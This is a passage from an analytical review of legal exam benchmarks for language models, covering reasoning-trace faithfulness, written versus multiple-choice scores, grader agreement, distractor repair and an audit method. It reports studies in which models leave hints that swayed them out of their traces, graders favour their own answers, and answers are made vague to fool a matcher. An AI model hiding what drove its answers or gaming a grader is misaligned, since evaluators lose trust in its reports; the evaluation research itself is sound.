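A model could write the first trace after it had already chosen C. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger therefore ran three checks before using their traces, and they still treat the traces only as soft evidence. In the first check, models usually kept the same answer when they reasoned first. This result is likely whether the traces explain the choices or justify choices the models had already made.

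In the second check, GPT-5 read a model's trace and correctly identified the option the model had chosen more than 90% of the time. This doesn't show that the model used the reasoning in the trace to choose its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that a trace can agree closely with an answer that the model took directly from the prompt. GPT-5 also couldn't tell from the traces which answers were correct.

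Ovalle and colleagues ran a larger version of this check, using another model to read traces from MMLU questions in six languages. The traces failed to support the chosen answer in 1–3% of English cases, 2–5% of Ukrainian cases and 9–13% of Korean cases, depending on which model wrote them. These rates are uncertain because the model reading the traces agreed with the human verdict on only 62.5% of 24 examples. Even when a trace fully supports the answer, that shows only that the two are consistent.

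In the third check, the researchers looked for influences on the models' answers that were missing from the traces. They altered the options in 42 ARC questions, for example by listing the correct answer twice or replacing it with "banana". For all three models, either the trace mentioned the change or the model switched its answer every time. But these changes were obvious, and a trace might not mention a subtler influence, such as an option sounding like correct law.

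Models sometimes omit what influenced their answers. *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an Anthropic study that added hints to questions, such as a remark that the user thought the answer was A. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, appeared to rely on a hint, its trace mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reported that reasoning models often acknowledged a hint in their thinking but left it out of the answer shown to the user. The measured rates depended on the program used to classify the traces, but the ranking of the models was stable.

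A model may also settle on an answer well before its trace reveals it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their internal activity while they were still reasoning. On easy recall questions from MMLU, internal activity allowed the answer to be predicted much earlier than the text of the trace did. On difficult science questions with several steps, the models showed more signs of genuine reasoning. Changes of direction in a trace also usually coincided with real changes inside the model, so the traces reflected at least some of the models' reasoning.

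This suggests that traces are least informative for items that mainly test recall of a rule, such as the Ukrainian item, though nobody seems to have tested this on legal exams. Traces may be more informative for questions that take several steps, such as the one about jurisdiction.

Legal traces raise a further problem because they cite authorities. Sadhu and colleagues distinguish whether the reasoning logically supports an answer from whether the answer depends on the authority named. In their CaseHOLD test, models seldom changed their choice when the cited case's name was removed, so a trace that relied on that name would often have given a reason the model didn't need. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026), a study of Taiwanese law, models answer multiple-choice questions with reasoning and, in a separate task, name the applicable article from the facts alone. This comparison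 is useful because a model that cites the right article only when the options are visible may have taken it from them.

An evaluator can also edit a step in the trace and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes valid traces, whose reasoning is correct, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model relied on. The coding sheet mostly measures validity, and editing the trace is a better test of faithfulness. In the first invented trace, the evaluator could change the deadline from 21 days to five, delete everything after that sentence and let the model continue. If the model relies on the deadline in the trace, it should now conclude that a week was too long and choose A. If it still chooses C without correcting the deadline, the rule in the trace probably didn't decide the answer.

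## Comparing choice scores with written legal answers

Some evaluators give the same models a multiple-choice exam and a written exam. As in the Colombian study, the questions change along with the format, so a lower written score may come from harder questions, stricter marking or poor writing rather than the lack of answer options.

### A Polish exam with both papers

The clearest comparison comes from an official exam for new members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues gave the exam to three models under the same time limits as human candidates in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025). The first part of the exam has 50 questions with two or three options each. In the second part, candidates read the facts of a dispute and have two hours to write a judgment. The models could search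 a database of statutes, commentary and past rulings.

The official examining committee marked the judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. The researchers also had GPT-4o mark them using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Choice paper | Judgment, marked by the committee | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70% | 8 | 85 |
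| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 | 90 |

Claude's choice score is misleading because a request limit let it answer only 30 of the 50 questions in time. It got 20 of those right.

Bielik, a small Polish open model, was only four points behind GPT-4.1 on the multiple-choice paper but 29 points behind on the written judgment. The committee gave all three models 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. Reading the facts doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since GPT-4.1 extracted procedural details such as dates and fees correctly about 98% of the time in a separate test on 101 cases. But its written judgment relied on irrelevant or misapplied rulings, and the committee said it had invented a problem that wasn't in the case.

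The committee found the decision in Claude's judgment formally correct, but the reasons were inconsistent and cited articles that don't exist. Despite these faults, Claude might well have earned the point on a multiple-choice question about whether the appeal should succeed.

Each model had one attempt at a single case. The researchers' program also split the task into steps and inserted fixed sentences into the formal part of the judgment, so it may have caused some of the faults. The result shows that a decent choice score doesn't guarantee a competent judgment, but it can't show how much of that score came from the options.

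### How people and models mark written answers

Examiners can give marks for the reasoning in a written answer as well as for its conclusion. Under the Thai bar exam's official marking rules, a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 point out of 10, while a wrong conclusion with good reasoning earns 2 to 4. Multiple-choice scoring would give the first answer full marks and the second none.

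However, examiners can disagree about how much reasoning is enough. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three Thai examiners marked the same 15 answers, five for each of three questions. On two questions they agreed fairly well (0.75, where 1 is perfect), and so did a panel of three models. On the third, about a company director's authority, the examiners' agreement was worse than chance.

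The examiners disagreed about three answers that reached the correct conclusion but cited only the general rule. The answers left out the exception for people who deal with the company in good faith, which decided the case. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave 1 or 2. It is unclear from the marking rules who is right.

The more generous examiners gave a good mark for a correct conclusion without the rule that leads to it, and most models did the same. Of the 26 models that marked these answers, 22 were in or near the generous range and none was consistently in the strict one. A written exam marked by models, like a multiple-choice one, can therefore reward a correct result without proper justification.

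Fan and colleagues checked their language-model graders before using them on LEXam's open questions. Three Swiss legal experts each marked the same 50 model-written answers from 0 to 10, and their marks differed by 1.95 points on average. The researchers then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B mark the answers and kept the lowest of the three marks. For each expert, they compared this mark and the expert's mark with the average of the other two experts' marks. The models' mark was closer to that average than the expert's was for 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert.

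Taking the lowest mark helps because a single model can grade too high, particularly when it grades its own answers. GPT-4o's marks were 1.19 points above the experts' average. Qwen3-32B gave its own answers 56.7 out of 100 across the whole test, while the other two graders gave them about 45. The choice of grader can also change which model ranks first. GPT-4o ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above GPT-5, while the other two graders ranked GPT-5 higher.

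GPT-4o's marks were much further from the human examiners' in Poland, where they were 51 to 77 points too high. Fan and colleagues may have found closer agreement because two lawyers refined their marking instructions over several rounds, partly to penalise false citations. A full judgment may also be harder to mark than an exam answer. Either way, a model that marks one kind of legal writing well may be useless for marking another.

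German examiners vary a lot too. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, cite an experiment in which 23 people graded 15 law exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by 6.5 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. For their own benchmark of German case solutions, Nagl and colleagues compared a model's marks with those of human reviewers who didn't know who or what had written each solution. The correlation was 0.76, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.60. The correlation is encouraging for ranking solutions, but it doesn't measure general leniency, because adding 20 points to every mark would leave it unchanged.

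### Swiss exams: similar rankings on different questions

LEXam has both formats, and 15 reasoning models took its open questions and its four-option questions. Their rankings are similar. GPT-5 came first on both, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was second on the open questions and fourth on the choice questions. Calculated from the published rankings, the rank correlation is about 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. These are the scores of some reasoning and other models:

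| Model | Four-option questions | Open questions (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4% | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.0% | 42.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.9% | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.0% | 10.0 |

Fan and colleagues write that models struggle especially with the open questions. The scores can't support this claim because they aren't comparable across the two formats. An open answer can get partial credit, while a choice answer is either right or wrong, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Gemma 3 12B was barely above chance on the choice questions but scored 41 out of 100 on the open ones, almost as much as GPT-4o-mini.

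The open and choice questions also cover different mixes of legal areas. Private law makes up 44% of the open questions in the test but only 12% of the choice questions. Public law was one of the easier areas for models on the open questions, but the hardest on the version with 16 options. A model's strengths in particular subjects could therefore raise one score and lower the other.

Similar model rankings on multiple-choice and written questions don't prove that the multiple-choice questions measure reasoning. Larger and better-trained models may be better both at writing legal analysis and at picking out likely options, which would produce the same ranking on both formats.

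One of LEXam's open questions shows what a written answer can reveal. Two people in Switzerland and one in France sign a contract that sends disputes either to "arbitration in Switzerland" or to the French courts. One of the Swiss parties wants to start arbitration against the other. The question is whether the Swiss statute on private international law decides if the clause is valid.

The professor's answer is no. The relevant chapter applies only if at least one party lives abroad, and under the case law the professor cites, only the parties to the proceedings count. Both live in Switzerland. The model answered yes, relied on an irrelevant article and never considered where the parties lived. The model grader gave this answer 0.2 out of 1.

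A yes-or-no version of this question would have tested the model's reasoning much less well. Its answer key might also be wrong today, because Switzerland amended the statute in 2021 so that the parties to the arbitration agreement count, including the one in France. "Yes" may now be correct, but the model's reasons for it would still be wrong.

### Taiwan: passing the bar exam on paper

*TW-LegalBench* (June 2026) has 16,493 choice questions from Taiwanese exams for 18 professional fields, and 117 essay questions from the exams for lawyers, judges and prosecutors. It tested 13 models on both. Two models graded the essays by checking each answer against the official marking scheme, which lists 580 points across all the questions, and labelling each point as correct, partly correct, wrong or missing.

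| Model | Choice questions | Essay points fully correct | Essay points missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.0% | 160 | 185 |
| GPT-5 | 76.7% | 166 | 185 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.9% | 160 | 183 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% | 115 | 173 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 52 | 220 |
| Llama-Taiwan 8B | 44.9% | 5 | 470 |

Five models reached the score required for admission as a lawyer. Qwen3-235B did best, although it ranked fourth on the choice questions. No model reached the score required for judges and prosecutors, and the top 3% of human candidates scored over 100 points more than Qwen, out of a possible 800.

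The admission mark for the lawyers' exam is about 350 out of 900 for the legal subjects, so a model can pass even if it misses many of the points. GPT-5 left out almost a third of the points and still came close to the average of the admitted candidates. Qwen's lead is harder to explain, since it had far fewer fully correct points than GPT-5. This may be partly because the point counts include an extra year and don't show how many marks each point was worth.

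The comparison with people is also uneven because human examiners marked the human candidates, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the models' essays, including their own. Averaging the two models' marks reduces the effect of either favoring its own essays, but not of any leniency they share. If they inflated marks by even half as much as GPT-4o did in Poland, some of the five models would probably have failed without that inflation.

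Choice questions aren't always the easier format. In one item, a widowed parent gives one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other NT$1.5 million to open a business, then dies leaving NT$3 million in cash. The models had to choose how much the first son inherits, and all 13 were wrong. Eleven chose NT$1.5 million, half of the cash, and two chose NT$0.75 million. Under Taiwan's Civil Code, the gift for the business counts as an advance on the inheritance, but the gift for studying doesn't. The estate is therefore treated as NT$4.5 million, and the first son's half is NT$2.25 million. That amount was among the options, but a model would have needed to apply the rule to identify it as correct.

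### Germany: newer models on full case solutions

The German results are the most relevant to principled reasoning, because law students in Germany must write out every step of the legal syllogism, including a definition of each element of the rule. In a May 2026 paper, Nagl and colleagues allocated 90 of the 100 marks to parts of the answer linked to these steps. They tested 12 models from several companies, with GPT-5.4-mini as the main grader.

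The test has 581 published exam cases, 15 new ones, and 531 short questions that include a yes-or-no decision. The pass mark for a case is 50.

| Model | Published cases, average mark | Published cases, passed | New cases, average mark | Short questions, correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8 | 83% | 68.3 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 78% | 66.6 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.7 | 76% | 69.3 | 81% |
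| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.7 | 46% | 58.6 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.6 | 26% | 63.5 | 76% |

The strongest models passed most of the cases without answer options. The published cases come with solutions that the models may have seen in training, but all five models in the table did better on the 15 new cases. Memorization is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the good marks, although the new cases may have been easier.

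The models' scores differ more on the written cases than on the short yes-or-no decisions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was seven points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on the decisions and 17 behind on the published cases. Their pass rates differ by 57 points, but that exaggerates the difference because the pass mark lies between the two models' average scores.

### Japan: older models and human examiners

Results from the written part of the Japanese bar exam are much worse, but the models are old. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, tested Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, both from 2024, and o3 from April 2025. Law-faculty experts marked 189 answers to 21 questions, rating 5.3% as good and none as excellent. The average score was 25.6 out of 100, and a real candidate who scores below 25 fails automatically.

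Each model answered every question under three conditions: with no help, with sample questions and answers in the prompt, and with the relevant statutes added to those samples. Claude 3 Opus improved from 22.3 to 30.4 and then to 37.1. o3 stayed at around 30, and GPT-4o never averaged more than 17.6.

The experts' comments suggest that the samples mainly improved how the models wrote. Without samples, the experts criticized the format of 10 of the 36 answers they commented on, for example for using fragments in bullet points. With samples, they criticized the format of only 2 of 32. Complaints about weak application of the law to the facts fell much less, from 13 of 36 to 10 of 32. A low written mark can therefore come partly from unfamiliarity with how exam answers are written, but these models also had trouble applying the law to the facts, which is a central step of legal reasoning.

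The written answers also contained many invented or misrepresented sources. A law graduate who checked every reference found errors in 295 of 441 references to precedents and 381 of 2,575 references to laws. A multiple-choice exam wouldn't normally reveal these errors, because a model can pick an option without citing anything.

### What a gap between the formats can mean

Rapid progress probably explains some of the difference in the Japanese and German results, but the exams and graders also differ. All the high written scores here come from models marking other models. The human examiners in Poland and Japan gave the best model about 37 out of 100. In Thailand, examiners marked answers from eight models without knowing that any models had taken part. The models averaged 13.1 out of 30, below the usual pass mark of 15. That exam took place in early 2026 with newly written questions, so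 old models or memorised questions don't easily explain the low average. It was still within the range of scores of the 42 law students who took the exam.

Harder questions and stricter marking should lower every model's written score, so they are a less obvious explanation when two models have similar multiple-choice scores but very different written scores. This happened with GPT-4.1 and Bielik in Poland, and with Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o in Taiwan. In LEXam, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5-nano scored 29.7% and 28.9% on the 16-option questions, but 51.7 and 27.3 on the open questions.

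Such pairs are exceptions, given how similar the overall rankings are, and dependence on options is only one possible cause. Llama-Taiwan 8B often got stuck repeating itself in its essays, which would hardly matter when the answer is a letter. GPT-5-nano may have run out of tokens, since Fan and colleagues limited reasoning models to 8,192 for the reasoning and answer combined. Its marks also varied much more than those of other weak models, which would happen if some of its answers were cut off or empty. The judgment Bielik wrote lacked basic parts such as a complete header. A model could have these problems with drafting or the test setup even if it never used the options to find an answer.

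Different models also vary in size, training data and language, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Nagl and colleagues include a cleaner comparison between versions of the same open model with and without reasoning. It can show how much reasoning improves written solutions, but not how much answer options raise choice scores.

A strong written score is easier to interpret than a gap between written and multiple-choice scores. A model solving an unpublished case has no options to choose from, so it has to find the issue and the rule itself. It may still borrow phrases and structure from similar cases, and a lenient grader may overlook a missing step. But good marks on many new cases, especially from human examiners, would be hard to explain if models could only match options. The German results already suggest that the strongest models can do more than that, but they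 don't show how those models answer when options are available.

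## Writing and checking legal multiple-choice tests

Written exams have no answer options to match, but somebody has to grade them, so evaluators will probably keep using multiple-choice questions. How much a model can gain by matching depends largely on how the examiner writes the options.

### Options that only point to the stem

Ovcharov ran the options-only test on LEXam's 1,655 four-option items with GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which had found many correct answers this way on the Ukrainian exam. Each scored 0.228 (95% interval 0.208 to 0.249). The interval ends just below the 0.25 expected by chance, so the models may have slightly preferred combinations that are seldom correct, but they clearly couldn't identify the correct answers from the options alone. With the question visible, they scored 0.808 and 0.642, respectively.

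The reason is that reference-style options, such as "i and iii", contain no law for a model to recognise. The longest such option is 33 characters, and 59.6% of the Ukrainian options are longer.

Ovcharov's conclusion that the problem can't arise with this format seems slightly too strong. Fan and colleagues also chose LEXam's distractors at random from the wrong combinations, which removes a cue that handwritten distractors can contain. An examiner writing by hand may start from the key and change one part of it. If the key is "i and iii", the distractors might be "i and iv", "ii and iii" and "i". Statement i then appears in three of the four options and iii in two, so a model could find the key by combining the most common statements.

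Reference-style options also prevent a model only from matching the text of the options. It can still match the statements in the stem, and it can eliminate options without judging every statement. Suppose the options are "i", "i and iii", "ii and iii" and "ii, iii and iv". A model that knows only that i is true can rule out the last two. If it also knows that iii is true, it can choose "i and iii" without considering ii or iv.

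An examiner can prevent this by listing every combination. Two statements need four options (neither, i, ii, or both), but five statements need 32. For long lists, it is simpler to ask whether each statement is true and give the point only if all the answers are right. It also seems best to avoid negative questions, such as "Which statements are incorrect?" Fan and colleagues found that these lowered scores for all groups of models, especially reasoning models.

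### Rewriting self-contained options

Some legal questions need full statements as options, for instance when the task is to choose the best argument. Ovcharov deleted the items in the Ukrainian question bank that one model could answer without the question, but stronger models could still answer remaining items this way, so Ovcharov also tried to repair the distractors.

One repair replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions in the same area of law, matched for type and length. All four options were then real law, so recognising real law should no longer have helped. On 197 items, Sonnet's accuracy when shown only the options fell from 0.386 to 0.168 (95% interval 0.122 to 0.226), while its accuracy on the full questions fell only from 0.792 to 0.746.

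Sonnet's score of 0.168 on the repaired items is below chance, so the options still contain information about the key. Ovcharov writes that the repaired items are as exploitable as the originals, since a test-taker could do the opposite of what Sonnet does. But rejecting Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three options would score only (1 − 0.168)/3, or about 0.277, while following Sonnet's choice on the original items scores 0.386. A test-taker who could rank all four options might gain more, but the repair seems to have helped more than Ovcharov suggests.

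Choosing replacements by similarity didn't produce a neutral set either. Replacements similar to the question also resembled one another, which made the key the odd one out, and replacements similar to the key reversed the cue. Borrowed options can also be too far from the topic. If only one option is about children, a model can match it to a question about a child. An options-only test can't detect this problem, but it probably wasn't large here, because Sonnet's score on the full questions didn't rise.

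Distractors written by a model may have a different weakness, in that models may be able to rule them out without seeing the question. Ovcharov had Sonnet write new ones for 113 items and a second model check that they were wrong. Without the question, Sonnet scored 0.381 on the new versions and 0.274 on the originals. It may have recognised its own writing, but the intervals overlap (0.296 to 0.473 and 0.201 to 0.363), so the sample is too small to establish this. Chandak and colleagues found a larger difference on general questions. A small model trained to answer from the options alone scored 39% on MMLU and 61% on an imitation of MMLU whose questions and options a language model had written. Test writers can easily avoid part of this risk by not writing distractors with a model from a family that the test will evaluate.

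Another approach, apparently untested, is to make every option correct for a different set of facts. In the Ukrainian item on legal capacity, each option could list everything that one group may do: children under 14, older minors, adults, or adults whom a court has declared incapable. Each list would have to be complete, because older minors keep the rights of younger ones. All four options would be real law, on the same topic and in the same style, so only the facts in the stem would determine which is correct. The examiner could also use the same options with four different stems, so that each option is the correct answer once.

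### Screening items with BenchMarker

Examiners can also screen existing items automatically. *BenchMarker* shows the options to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the question. Each model reasons step by step, chooses an option and guesses the question. The toolkit takes a majority vote, and a judge model compares the guessed question with the real one. If the models choose the correct answer but fail to guess the question, the toolkit flags the item as having a shortcut. For example, if the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, choosing the can because it is the only drink would be a shortcut, but inferring that the question is about recycling would not.

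As the judge, GPT-5 agreed with people on 82% of items about whether the two questions matched (0.61 after correcting for chance). The researchers then screened 12 benchmarks, none of them specifically legal. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of the items from the options, but the toolkit flagged only 6% as shortcuts. It flagged 12% of MMLU and 31% of HellaSwag. Removing the flagged items didn't change the ranking of ten models.

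This distinction needs to be stricter for legal questions. The human annotators counted two questions as matching if they tested the same concepts. For the Ukrainian item, "What may a minor do independently?" might count as a match, even though the answer depends on the person's age. BenchMarker could then clear an item that models had solved without the decisive fact. A legal version should require the guessed question to include that fact.

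BenchMarker also checks 19 rules for writing questions, such as having only one correct answer and using plausible distractors. Broken rules affected scores more than shortcuts did. Models were less accurate on items that broke two or more rules, and removing those items moved some models by up to two places in the ranking.

Repairs can introduce such errors. MMLU-Pro used a language model to write extra distractors for MMLU, and BenchMarker estimates that the share of items with a distractor that is actually correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one item, the new distractor "does not change" meant the same thing as the key, "zero". When the researchers asked three models to fix faulty TruthfulQA items, the share with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64–68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new error.

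A legal examiner should therefore recheck the items after every repair, and shouldn't rely on a model alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's chance-corrected agreement with people about writing errors was 0.53 on benchmark questions but only 0.33 on real student exams. Deciding whether a second option is legally defensible is probably harder than spotting unclear grammar.

### Matching free answers to a reference

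An evaluator can also remove the options and use answer matching, which Chandak and colleagues recommend. The model under test sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same as a reference, usually the text of the original key. This is easier than grading without a reference because the second model doesn't have to solve the question.

Chandak and colleagues first tested this on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers exactly. They measured agreement with the program on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

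| Method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Grading without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

The low agreement for multiple choice came mostly from questions that the tested model got right with the options but wrong without them.

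For questions with answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers graded four models' answers by hand and compared the results on 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Recent matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Because the human graders also compared answers with the reference, this result shows that a model can apply an answer key much as a person would, but not that the key is correct.

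This is a serious limit in law, because the comparison included only questions that both graders considered specific and that had a single correct answer. This filter greatly reduced the share of law questions. A matching model would mark a defensible answer wrong if the key gave the opposing one, and it would also grade by a key that a new statute had made outdated.

Answer matching should work well for a question like the one about BusinessMart's principal place of business, where the answer is one state. If several answers are legally correct, Chandak and colleagues suggest listing all of them as references. If the reasons matter more than the outcome, they suggest having a model grade responses with a detailed marking scheme.

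A model could also try to get past the matching model with a vague answer, or one that names several outcomes. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this, but *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) studies vague, wordy and partly contradictory answers. Lawyers often have good reasons to qualify an answer, so a ban on hedging would be unfair. An evaluator could let the model explain any uncertainty but require one final outcome, and tell the matching model to reject answers such as "California or Florida".

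### How many items to use

Small samples make it hard to distinguish a weak cue from luck. For an accuracy p on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Near 25% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points with 100 items, 4 points with 400, 3 points with 800 and 1 point with 8,000. An options-only score of 28% would be unremarkable on 400 items but strong evidence of a cue or a position habit on 8,000.

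In Ovcharov's sample of 400 filtered items, nine models appeared to be at chance. On the full set of 8,128 items, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.015 above chance, with an interval of 0.005 to 0.024. All the models had answered the same 400 items, so an unusually easy or hard sample would affect all their scores together. Their scores shifted by an average of 0.010 between the sample and the full set.

The items should also be a random sample from each area of law. The first 2,000 items in the published Ukrainian file would be a poor choice, because 74% of them are about administrative law.

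Related items provide less information than the formula assumes. LEXam's 1,655 four-option items come from at most 761 original exam questions, so some items share statements. If items come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is about n/(1 + (m − 1)r). For example, 400 items in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 have an effective sample size of about 182, which raises the margin of error for accuracy near 25% from 4 points to 6.

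Missing answers can matter as much as sampling error. Llama 3.1 8B gave no readable letter on 47.5% of the full Ukrainian questions, and Ovcharov left those questions out of the model's score. Most of the missing answers from another model, Pixtral Large, were server errors that the program had recorded as empty replies. An evaluator should keep every reply, retry server errors and report how many answers are missing.

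### An audit for legal tests

No single check separates matching from reasoning, but an evaluator can run several on the same questions. The check in the first row below takes little enough work to run on every question. The others can use a smaller sample because a lawyer has to review the changed questions or the answers.

| Test | Hold fixed | Report | Result that suggests matching | Main false alarm |
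|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the question | Options and their order | Options-only accuracy, habit score and excess, for several strong models | Excess clearly above zero | The model infers the question, or knows the law but also uses the facts when it sees them |
| Change a decisive fact | Options and all other facts | Share of pairs with both answers right, and changes after irrelevant edits | Choice stays on the old key | Both options are defensible after the change |
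| Hide the options | Question and room to reason | Free-answer accuracy, and the gain from options beyond guessing | Large gain beyond guessing | The question is unclear alone, or the grader rejects correct answers |
| Use closer distractors | Question, key and number of options | Accuracy with distractors close in wording and with distractors close in law | Larger fall with distractors close in wording | A close distractor is also correct |
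| Replace the key with a None option in some items | Question and distractors | Wrong-pick rate, and how often the model picks None when the key is present | Picks a distractor on items it could otherwise answer | A distractor becomes the best answer, or the model avoids None options |
| Read the traces | Prompt and room to reason | Share that state the rule and apply it to the decisive facts | Options rejected for their wording, facts ignored | The model used the facts but left them out of the trace |

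If the options are reference-style, an evaluator learns nothing by hiding the whole question, so it is better to hide only the facts of the case and leave the legal statements visible.

The evaluator should choose the sample sizes and comparisons before seeing the results. Otherwise, with six tests and several models, chance alone will probably make some result look like matching.

### The audit applied to an invented model

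Suppose a model scores 84% on a test of 400 four-option items with self-contained options. With the question hidden, it scores 46%, while its habit of favoring certain answer positions would alone earn 26%. The difference is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The options therefore contain substantial clues to the answers, but this doesn't show how the model reached 84%.

A lawyer then changes a decisive fact in 150 of the items so that another option becomes correct. The model was right on 126 of the originals. On the changed versions of those 126, it chooses the new correct answer in 105, keeps the old answer in 15 and picks another option in 6. It gets both versions right in 70% of the 150 pairs. A model that ignored the question would get no pairs right, and one that was right on 84% of each version, with independent errors, would get both right in 0.84 × 0.84, or about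 71%, of pairs. Irrelevant edits change the model's answer in 4% of items. The model uses the facts in most cases.

Of the model's 21 errors on the changed versions, 15 repeated the old key. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, only about seven would have done so. The old key may simply be the most tempting wrong option, but in 11 of the 15 cases the changed fact never appears in the trace, and matching is a reasonable explanation for those.

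Grading errors can look like matching when the options are hidden. On 200 questions that make sense without options, the model scores 85% with them and 72% without. Guessing among the options would raise the 72% to 79%, which leaves six points unexplained. But when a lawyer rereads the 56 rejected answers, eight are correct. This raises the score without options to 76%, and guessing would bring it to 82%. The remaining three-point gap is within the margin of error.

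The model's score on the 400 items falls from 84% to 81% when the distractors resemble the stem in wording, and from 84% to 74% when they are close in law. The errors seem to come more from gaps in legal knowledge than from matching words.

In the last experiment, a None option replaces the key in 120 of the 400 items and is added to the other 280, which keep their key. The model picks a distractor in 48 of the 120, a wrong-pick rate of 40%, and wrongly picks None in 5% of the 280. The lawyer finds that removing the key made a distractor defensible in 20 of the 120 items. The model had chosen that distractor in 15 of them and None in the other five. Without these 20 items, the wrong-pick rate is 33 out of 100. The model would have missed about 16 of those 100 even with the key present, so in at least 17 it picked a distractor instead of None but would probably have picked the key if it had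 been there.

The evaluator could then report the 84% together with the 70% for changed pairs and the 33% wrong-pick rate. The model usually follows the facts, but it often accepts a wrong option when none is correct. If a second model had the same 84% and the same options-only score but kept its old answer in 100 of the 126 pairs, its 84% would be mostly evidence of matching.
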